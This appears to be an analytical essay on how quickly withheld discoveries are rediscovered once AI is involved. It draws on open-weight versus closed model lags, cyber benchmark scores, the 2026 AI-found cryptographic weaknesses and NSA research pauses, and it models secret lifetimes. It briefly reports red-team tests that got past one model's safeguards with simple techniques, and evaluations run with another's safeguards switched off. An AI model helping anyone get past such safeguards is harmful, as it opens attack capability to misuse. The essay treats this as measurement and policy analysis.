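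Epoch AI's index is broader, combining about fifteen sets of tests, most of them about exploiting known flaws. In June Epoch AI estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. So GPT-5.5 matched the early version within weeks, but it probably did not match the version that Anthropic was restricting.

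Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 171 on the cyber index in October, six points above Mythos Preview. By December, the tests that had distinguished Mythos Preview in April were out of date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models got through a much better defended network in every completed run. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have used the models this way.

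Anthropic was more concerned about models without effective safeguards. On 14 August, the Chinese developer Z.ai said its GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's figures roughly support Anthropic's claim about capability, since GLM-5.3 scored 160, a little below Mythos Preview.

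The next open-weight model closed the remaining gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's model with the successor to Mythos Preview on three new simulated networks. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, about five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and seven months after it announced Mythos Preview. Stamos's guess in April that defenders had about six months was close.

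Anthropic's partners seem to have used the time. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software with Mythos Preview. Some of these finds may have come from greater effort rather than a better model, because Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in free use.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are useful for measuring a capability lag because their release dates are public and their developers can't restrict who uses them after release. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and their estimates differ by a factor of about three.

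In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) compared open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. In October GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model, with a score of 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 roughly matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

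*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked at general ability instead, using an index by the company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

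These estimates differ partly because of when the counting stops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released, and the lag grew to 93 days because no better open-weight model came out in the next 29 days. Lee and Barry also counted up to the date of their analysis. Counting to the August release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 instead would give roughly four to six months. The lag at release is a better measure of how long a capability was unavailable to the public.

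Open-weight models may also lag further behind in cyber than in general capabilities, though the evidence is mixed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a model from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and about as well as one from seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI did little to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms rated GLM-5.2 level with leading American models, but the firms tested investigating attacks and finding flaws, not carrying out a long attack.

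Estimates of the lag in general ability also depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found that open-weight models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may tune their models to the public tests, or the questions may have ended up in the training data. Either would make the lag look shorter on public tests than it is.

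| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | 4 to 6 months |
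| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private tests | 8 to 10 months |

All of these estimates compare an open-weight model with closed models it has already matched, so they don't cover capabilities that no open-weight model has reached yet. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points on the index Raschka used, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and nobody knows how long that gap will take to close. AISI similarly warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Mythos 5 within the usual range.

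The estimates also start from the day a closed model became available. Raschka notes that developers may have had private models with the same scores earlier, in which case the original developer had the capability for longer than the estimated lag.

### Why a lag is not a rediscovery time

If four months were the median time to rediscovery, the rediscovery rate would be about 2 a year, roughly twenty times the rate in Clancy's illustration for important papers. But some factors unrelated to independent discovery also shorten a capability lag, and others lengthen it.

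Publication shortens the time a developer can keep a method to itself. Gokaslan and Cohen worked from OpenAI's paper, and any developer that trained a reasoning model after January 2025 could read how DeepSeek had done it. Staff moves also shorten it, as they did in the Bicron case. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where both companies are based, generally doesn't let employers bar people from joining a competitor. Even engineers who take no documents when they change jobs will remember which experiments failed.

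People disagree about how much distillation shortens the lag. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. Distillation resembles reverse engineering because it works only if the developer lets people use the model. It copies some of what the model can do without revealing how the developer trained it.

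A model trained on another model's answers may also lack abilities that the original developer blocks. When the US standards agency NIST tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, on 41 known flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most cyber-capable models managed it 20 times on average. The Decoder suggests that because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, a company that trained on Claude's answers would have few examples to learn from. Moonshot may equally have put less effort into its model's hacking ability.

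A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 claimed that models distilled without permission don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise finding flaws in controlled environments, which doesn't require a rival's outputs. A model's ability can therefore come partly from copying and partly from independent work, and a benchmark score can't show how much came from each.

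A shortage of computing power, by contrast, can make secrets seem to last longer than they do. GPT-2 needed about $50,000 worth of computing power, but leading models now need far more, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the chip ban, not money, was the company's problem. A developer in that position may know how to build a model long before it has the chips to train one, much as physicists in 1946 could understand the bomb but lacked the factories to make it. Some of the lag would then remain even if every leading developer published its methods.

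## Does research done by AI shorten the time to rediscovery?

Developers with enough computing power can also use their models to do research. This should shorten the time to rediscovery, since doubling the number of equally good teams halves the median delay.

But that is true only if the teams search independently, and teams that use the same model don't. Copies of a model have identical weights, so they tend to try the same approaches and get stuck in the same places. Models from different developers are probably also alike, though less so, because developers train them on much of the same public text and borrow one another's methods.

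Suppose 100 teams each have a 1 percent chance of making a certain discovery this year. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. Now suppose they all ask the same model, and there is a 1 percent chance that it can find the answer. Either every team makes the discovery or none does, so the chance that anyone makes it is only 1 percent.

If the teams work independently, one team's success doesn't change the 63 percent chance that at least one of the others will succeed too. If they share a model, that success shows that the model can find the answer, so everyone else who asks will get it. Shared models can therefore make a particular discovery less likely but much harder to keep secret once someone has made it.

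Real cases fall between these extremes. A model can give different answers to the same question, and a finding may have needed an expert's guidance or a great deal of computing. Even an outsider with an excellent model won't rediscover the finding unless they are interested enough in the subject to ask about it.

### What a six-month lag does to a secret

Suppose a company uses a new model to find an important result, and withholds it. Without AI, outsiders would rediscover such results at a rate of 0.1 a year. Six months later they get a comparable model and the rate jumps to 2 a year, which means that they then need another six months, on average, to ask the right question and check the answer. After the jump, the chance that the result is still secret at *t* years is

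e^(−0.1 × 0.5) × e^(−2 × (*t* − 0.5))

The median delay is about ten months, compared with seven years at the old rate. The last column of the table covers the case where only half of such results are within reach of the outsiders' model and the old rate still applies to the rest.

| Time since the discovery | Still secret, no AI | Still secret, all within reach | Still secret, half within reach |
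|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 6 months | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 9 months | 93% | 58% | 75% |
| 12 months | 90% | 35% | 63% |
| 24 months | 82% | 5% | 43% |

The three columns are identical for the first six months, when 5 percent of a company's secrets end. Judging by that period alone, the company might expect the rest to last for years, but soon afterward everyone would become able to discover a large share of them.

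The lag determines when rediscovery becomes a risk, but the delay after that depends on how many people are interested. If outsiders were already waiting to ask the new model the question, the median delay would be just over six months at a rate of 20 a year and about 21 months at 0.5 a year.

The lag can also give at most six months of protection in this example. It starts when the company first has the model, so if its researchers took four months to make the discovery, outsiders would have a comparable model only two months later. Results in the last column that are out of reach may also come within reach later, because each better model that outsiders get can bring another jump.

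The relevant lag depends on who the secret is being kept from. A rival developer may have a comparable model within weeks, while criminals who need an open-weight model have recently had to wait several months.

### The cryptographic findings of 2026

Most encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a model that is good at mathematics may also be good at finding weaknesses in encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the US government they were progressing much faster than expected on such problems. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Their private talks with officials had begun in the summer.

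The public learned of this through confusing announcements. On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. It described a theoretical attack that did not threaten systems in use. Two days later the NSA and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies judged that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to the new standards.

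*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that day that the NSA had named neither the companies nor the algorithms. The NSA also did not say whether the discoveries went beyond what was already public. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not identify the algorithms, and he expected the threat to remain a matter for national security agencies, not ordinary criminals.

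In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but did not affect the new standards. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

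By then the government had also tried to slow the research itself. A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's pause began in October, and both said Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei is less certain that every company complied. He adds that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, which is a concern about leaks rather than rediscovery.

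The NSA had also sent the companies proposed rules. Reuters reported that under these rules, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, the NSA would get the first look at any significant code-breaking result, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions. Critics doubted that the rules could work, because researchers abroad would not have to follow them.

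A clearance requirement would also reduce the number of people searching inside the companies, which employ many foreign experts. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

One source in the same report said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some people put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The pause did not necessarily use up two-thirds of that lead, because the companies paused one kind of research, not the development of better models. Published estimates of the lag also usually compare released models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses with unreleased ones.

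### What could outsiders work out?

In its guidance of 2 December, the NSA told operators to look for several encryption methods that it does not approve for national security systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds* that the NSA did not say anyone had broken or weakened these methods. But the guidance was the most detailed official document available, and cryptographers immediately began studying it for clues.

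Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that the discovery probably concerned 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of methods that protects much of today's web traffic. The NSA had listed these curves, but not RSA, among the methods to look for, and it accepted RSA and a larger curve as temporary substitutes. It also accepted a combination of old and new methods that it had previously advised against, which Valsorda took as a sign of great haste. He thought the attack needed no quantum computer, because the agencies reported no advance in building one.

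Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified RSA and the larger curve, so he would have expected them in the new document whether or not anyone had found an attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each broad type, so an algorithm it leaves out is not necessarily insecure. These are good objections to the argument from the list, but they don't explain why the NSA changed its advice on combining methods.

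*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several other clues from people who had, or might have had, private information. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him a common 256-bit curve was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. Prince soon retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026).

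People speculated despite the official silence. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes rumours that banks and large parts of the internet would become vulnerable within days or weeks.

The time to rediscovery depends less on whether any of these guesses was right than on how easily someone can now test them. In the 1990s, outsiders who saw that the NSA had changed the SHA hash function still needed years to find an attack on the original. Today, a group with a sufficiently capable model could have it examine each suspected method in turn. The group would also know from the companies' statement that there is something to find and that AI models have found it. The warning probably raised the rediscovery rate, but it may still have been worth giving, since system owners need time to replace their encryption.

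### Did the two companies make the same discovery?

The joint statement suggests a multiple but doesn't prove one. "Separately found weaknesses" could mean that the two companies found the same weakness, different ones, or partly overlapping sets. The officials' wording doesn't settle it either, because the American agencies referred to "discoveries" and Whitehouse to "a discovery".

Without dates, outsiders can't calculate the gap. It might have been days, as in a race between two protein laboratories, or several months. Outsiders also can't easily judge how independent the companies were. Both were talking to the same officials, and an official could have hinted at what the other company had, even by asking a careful question. Nothing in the public record shows that this happened.

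If the two companies did find different weaknesses, that would not be reassuring, because it could mean that current models can find several, and an attacker needs only one.

The companies wrote that they looked because they test what their models can do in cryptography before releasing them, which makes a near-tie more plausible. If every leading developer puts similar questions to each new model, somebody will ask soon after the capability appears, and the rate of rediscovery in the worked example should rise sharply. Developers outside the United States might not run such tests for safety, but they have other obvious reasons to try.

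Perhaps neither company was first. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Whitehouse's remark that the discovery was new is some evidence that it did not, but he referred questions to the NSA when asked who had made the discovery. If the agency did know, the companies independently rediscovered an older secret, as public researchers did with differential cryptanalysis, and the true gap between discovery and rediscovery could be many years.

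The time that has passed since then is weak evidence of how long the secret will last. If the companies had the weaknesses by the end of the summer, the details had been secret for about ten weeks when the agencies made their announcement. Even at a rediscovery rate of 2 a year, about two in three secrets would last that long. A foreign government that found the same weaknesses would also have strong reasons to keep quiet.

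### Duplicate flaws and duplicate proofs

One pair of companies can't show how common such coincidences are. Maintainers of large software projects are better placed to count them, because they receive dated reports of flaws from many people who can't see one another's reports. If AI tools lead people to the same flaws, maintainers should get more duplicate reports.

A rise in duplicates has at least two possible causes, and they have different consequences for secrets. One is that more people are searching. If 100 people each report one flaw at random from a program that has 1,000, about 9 percent of the reports will match at least one other. With 200 people, the figure rises to 18 percent, and every flaw is about twice as likely to be found by a given date.

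If the original 100 people all use a model that can find only 100 of the 1,000 flaws, about 63 percent of their reports will match another, even though no more people are searching than before. Anyone withholding one of those 100 flaws will probably lose the secret quickly. The other 900 are safer to withhold than when the same people searched by hand, at least until a better model comes out. A maintainer who sees only that duplicates are increasing can't tell whether more people are searching or people are using the same model, without knowing which tool each person used.

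Some duplicates would not be independent, an objection Dave Aitel raised about the 2017 count of rediscovered flaws. For example, people may copy the same published instructions for searching a particular program.

Developers often try their models on the same mathematics problems, which allows another comparison. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved the same five of the six problems. The companies announced their results two days apart, on 19 and 21 July.

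One would expect these results from models with similar abilities, but they are weak evidence about how long secrets hold. The organisers set both models the same questions at the same time, so the short gap between the results reflects the date of the competition. The sixth problem was also very hard for the human contestants, so the models may have failed on it because it was difficult rather than because they reason in similar ways.

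Two AI proofs of the same open problem would be stronger evidence, but they would face the same objection that critics have raised to lists of multiples since Ogburn and Thomas. Developers announce their successes and seldom list the problems that only one model, or none, solved. They also favor famous problems, where a second proof is most likely. A developer with an unfinished proof may hurry to publish when a rival announces one, and a model that can search the web may have read the rival's proof first.

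Even a fair count of duplicate proofs would not apply to every kind of secret. A famous conjecture is stated precisely, and a computer can check a formal proof of it. A weakness in a cipher or a program is often easy to check too, because the attack either works or doesn't. A model can make thousands of attempts at such problems and discard the failures. It has less advantage when nobody has thought of the question, as with differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s, or when the answer depends on a slow experiment. In 1940 a capable model could have given German physicists reason to remeasure how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, but they would still have had to obtain very pure carbon and do the experiment.

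## Does the base rate cap the delay that secrecy can buy?

Rediscovery rates vary so widely that the cap on a secret's delay is hard to estimate, but this variation doesn't rule out a cap. If few outsiders are looking for a finding, the expected time to rediscovery is long, and so is the delay that secrecy can provide. A more serious problem is the assumption that a discoverer who keeps quiet doesn't affect anyone else's search. That assumption holds for Henry Cavendish, who simply didn't publish, but not for a government that also tells other people to stop looking.

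### The version that holds

Suppose that a holder hides a finding and does nothing else to outsiders. Let *R* be the time until one of them rediscovers it, and *L* the time until it gets out in any other way, such as a leak. The secret lasts until the earlier of the two:

duration = min(*R*, *L*) ≤ *R*

A secret delays outsiders for as long as it holds, because immediate publication would have given them the finding on the first day. If secrecy binds only the holder and leaves everyone else's search unchanged, this delay cannot exceed the time to rediscovery, and leaks shorten it. The limit applies to every secret, so the expected delay cannot exceed the expected time to rediscovery, even if the rate of rediscovery changes over time or some findings are harder than others.

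The limit applies to an average, so one long-lived secret can't refute it. At a constant rate, 37 percent of secrets outlast the mean time to rediscovery, and 14 percent last more than twice that long. If outsiders have a 10 percent chance of finding something each year, the mean is 9.5 years, but about one secret in seven will last at least 19 years.

An organisation that depends on many secrets can't count on being lucky with all of them. Suppose a weapon relies on ten separate secrets, each with a 10 percent chance of being discovered in any year, and stops working if outsiders find any one of them. The chance that all ten survive the first year is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 percent, and the average wait for the first loss is about eleven months.

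### Can a regime reduce the number of searchers?

A government can try to reduce the number of searchers by pausing research, withdrawing funding, requiring security clearances or limiting access to computing power. If it succeeds, the delay can exceed the original cap, because fewer searchers are left to make the discovery.

But a government seldom controls everyone. If a share *f* of the search takes place beyond its reach, it can't push the rate below *f* times the old one. Restrictions may also encourage the remaining searchers by suggesting that there is something to find, as American physicists' silence did for Georgy Flerov in 1942. If the outsiders then search *k* times as hard,

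new rate = *f* × *k* × old rate

| Share of the search beyond the regime's reach | Mean delay if outsiders' effort stays the same | Mean delay if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times as long | 2.5 times as long |
| 50% | Twice as long | Unchanged |
| 80% | 1.25 times as long | 0.6 times as long |

If a government's restrictions double the search effort elsewhere, the government gains nothing if it controls half of the search and ends up worse off if it controls only a fifth. Nobody has measured how much attention a restriction attracts, but the announcements about AI and cryptography in December 2026 were conspicuous. Geo News reported that they set off a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography.

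Limits on physical materials are easier to enforce than limits on what people study. Even so, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The institute thinks the effort was at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

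In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that advanced chips are not a similar bottleneck for AI, at least not for long. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly. Something that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

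Toner concludes that export controls on chips could reduce the number of developers able to train the most advanced models, but could not keep a fixed level of capability from spreading. The controls would therefore lower the rediscovery rate for a while, but it would rise again as costs fell. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) add that controlling which systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls also block beneficial uses.

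### What if outsiders lack the materials or skill?

Outsiders who learn a secret may still lack the materials to use it. That can postpone a weapon by years, but it doesn't raise the limit on how much delay secrecy adds, since outsiders would need the same materials if the finding were public. Suppose a country takes five years to build a weapon once it has the design. If the design stays secret for three years, the country has the weapon in at most eight years instead of five, so secrecy adds no more than three years.

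The delay may be shorter than the time the secret holds. If the country can start on its factories at once and needs the design only in the fifth year, a secret that lasts three years causes no delay. To delay the country, its rivals would also have to restrict the materials.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps outsiders in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. Who falls in the zone depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight is most useful to experts who couldn't quite have reached it themselves, while code helps people with less skill, and a trained model's weights help those who can't pay for training.

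A single cap can therefore mislead. A foreign intelligence agency might rediscover an attack within months, while a criminal gang might never find it on its own. The gang would have to wait until somebody published the method or sold an easy-to-use tool, which could be long after the first rediscovery. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a disclosure only by its effect on the most capable attackers.

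### What if the next finder also keeps quiet?

If Anthropic and OpenAI found the same cryptographic weakness in 2026, a second discovery has already happened, and the weakness is still secret because both companies withheld the details. The limit on the delay is then the expected time until a hostile outsider finds the weakness or any finder reveals it, which can be much longer than the time to the first rediscovery.

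Whether harmless finders keep quiet depends partly on what they expect of one another. Researchers sometimes defend publishing a risky result by saying that another group would soon publish it anyway, but that group could say the same about a third. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think researchers should set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every group withheld the result, being first would no longer be a reason to publish.

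When many researchers can make a finding, a rule against publishing it is likely to keep it secret only if almost all of them comply. If ten groups eventually reach the result and each independently has a 20 percent chance of publishing, there is only an 11 percent chance that none of them will.

Hostile rivals who make the same discovery also keep quiet, so a holder can't tell from their silence whether a secret is still safe. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) expects that if China broke widely used encryption first, it would use the break to gather intelligence and would almost certainly not cause visible damage. An American official could then believe that a secret had lasted five years when a rival had been using it for four of them.

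### What if the holder is far ahead?

Shevlane and Dafoe describe an extreme "Einstein case", in which only a handful of the world's most capable scientists could have produced the knowledge. Outsiders are then very unlikely to discover it themselves, so publication helps everyone who can use it. The cap still holds in such a case, but the base rate for ordinary findings would put it far too low.

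Someone who holds a secret will find it hard to know whether it belongs in this category. People who have struggled with a problem know how hard it was for them, but not how far others have got. In 1952, Hans Bethe thought a similar Soviet hydrogen bomb project was unlikely, but Soviet scientists had the idea by January 1954. Structural biologists make the opposite mistake and greatly overestimate their risk of being scooped.

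If an AI model made the discovery, the model owner's lead over other developers is a better guide to how long the secret will hold than the difficulty of the result for a human expert.

### How much does publication change?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the value of a discovery is the value of having the information earlier than people otherwise would. A mathematician who solves a problem one year before somebody else would have gives the world one extra year's use of the solution. By the same reasoning, withholding a dangerous finding prevents only the harm that would come from people having it sooner.

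A contributor to the online discussion *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* goes further, saying that the time gained is basically zero when two groups are very close, and "actually zero" in cases of multiple discovery. The second claim goes too far, because the discoveries can be decades apart, as Gregor Mendel's work on heredity and its rediscovery were. But the contributor makes the good point that several groups that understand a discovery are likely to take it in different directions, which makes further discoveries more likely.

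The cap therefore applies to the withheld finding, but not necessarily to later work that builds on it, which secrecy can delay for longer. Suppose a published result would lead twenty groups to look for an application, and they would find one within two years. If the result stays secret for three years and one group then rediscovers it and tells nobody, that group might need ten years to find the application alone. The application would then arrive after thirteen years instead of two, a delay of eleven years, although the finding was only three years late.

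Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders would have had the knowledge anyway. A company such as Facebook employs many AI researchers, so it may discover a new way of abusing its platform before most attackers do. The company would then learn little from publication of the method, while attackers who couldn't have worked it out would be helped.

Even defenders who learn something new may be unable to act on it. A software maker can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. But in 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that no simple countermeasure short of replacing the whole system was completely effective. Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are more like the locks than the software, because they exploit ordinary habits. For example, criminals have already imitated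 a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice.

### The dispute over AI cryptography research

Blaze is also an experienced critic of government controls on cryptography. On 30 November 2026, before reports that the NSA wanted to restrict AI research on cryptography, Blaze (2026) wrote on social media that the field improves because people make inconvenient discoveries, and that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had reportedly already paused that AI research at the NSA's request.

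The best argument for the pause is that it prevents theft, because an unmade discovery can't leak. Officials feared that China might steal the companies' work. The NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing technology, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It said it was helping the companies protect themselves from foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and people. VandeHei called the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking" and noted that the secret had held for months.

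Mowshowitz also supports letting the government decide, and thinks it can largely ban this kind of mathematics in practice. But he expects the pause to gain only a few months to a year or two. He points out that the companies put far more effort into their models than into breaking encryption, so anyone who stole a model could repeat the paused research with fairly little effort. The companies are also still training better models, so if they resumed the research later, they might find many weaknesses quickly.

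Critics mostly argue that the pause leaves foreign researchers free to continue. Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", according to Geo News. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, writes that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, who predicts that Chinese open-weight models will make the same discoveries six to nine months later, and that their users won't disclose them responsibly. Mowshowitz guesses the gap will be closer to twelve months.

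The critics' argument is strongest for weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Pausing the leading companies delays the first discovery only until the next group of developers catches up. If Carter is right about the lag, a one-year pause would let foreign developers find some weaknesses before American developers, and American defenders would get no warning.

The pause can't slow a foreign search for weaknesses that the companies have already found. It can only reduce the risk of a leak, by limiting how many people work on the details and how much they write down. The government could get much of that benefit by protecting the existing results, without stopping the search for new weaknesses.

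A pause can also slow the defence. Sam Altman, who supports the government's role, said in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that designers of new encryption methods need to look for attacks on them, and that those attacks can probably be used against older methods too. A ban on finding attacks would therefore make it harder to test the replacements.

Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, adds a reason to distrust the NSA. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys government agencies would hold. Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had secretly influenced a standard for generating cryptographic keys, which NIST later withdrew. These cases show that outside researchers can catch mistakes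 and abuses that the government would not report. They are weaker evidence of how long a secret would last, because in both cases the government was promoting a weak product rather than hiding a discovery.

Goldwasser supports being careful about disclosing discoveries, but distinguishes this from slowing down discovery itself. The defensible version of the cap supports her distinction. Withholding the details of an attack delays outsiders without stopping defenders from replacing the vulnerable encryption, as long as someone tells them what to replace. In December 2026, nobody had officially named the affected algorithms. Soghoian worried that a rushed upgrade based on clues would cost more than a planned one and could knock important systems offline.

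Waiting before saying more can also help. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that weakening a mathematical assumption does not necessarily break the encryption that relies on it. A few weeks of checking can prevent a false alarm and adds little risk unless the rediscovery rate is extremely high.

### A defence that needs twelve months

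Toner calls the time between a dangerous capability first appearing and spreading widely an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments should use it to prepare, for instance by helping power grid operators improve their security, rather than hope to prevent the spread forever. Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how soon outsiders are likely to succeed and how quickly defenders can act.

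Suppose a laboratory finds an attack, and defenders need twelve months to replace the systems it threatens. The three rediscovery rates in the table are roughly those for an ordinary scientific paper, a software flaw in its first year, and a finding with a 50% chance of being rediscovered within six months. If leaks are independent of rediscovery, the chance that the secret lasts the year is the chance of no rediscovery multiplied by the chance of no leak.

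| Chance of rediscovery per year | Secret lasts 12 months, no leaks | With a 10% chance of a leak | With a 30% chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 88% | 68% |
| 20% | 80% | 72% | 56% |
| 75% | 25% | 22.5% | 17.5% |

At a rediscovery rate of 2.5 percent, nearly all of the danger comes from leaks, so the laboratory should spend its effort on security. At 75 percent, preventing leaks hardly helps, but finishing the defence in six months would double the chance of success from 25 to 50 percent. Toner recommends forecasting which dangerous capabilities are coming. If a forecast let defenders start three months before the discovery, the secret would need to last only nine months, and the chance of success would be 35 percent.

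Secrecy can be useful even if it fails three times in four, because a secret that ends in the ninth month still spares the defenders nine months of exposure. If the laboratory published the attack at once, attackers could use it for the whole twelve months. The table shows how long attackers would have on average if the laboratory kept the attack secret, ignoring leaks, and what would happen if secrecy made the defence take twice as long.

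| Chance of rediscovery per year | Average exposure if the defence takes 12 months | Average exposure if secrecy stretches it to 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Less than a week | About 2.5 weeks |
| 20% | 1.2 months | 4.6 months |
| 75% | 5.5 months | 15.9 months |

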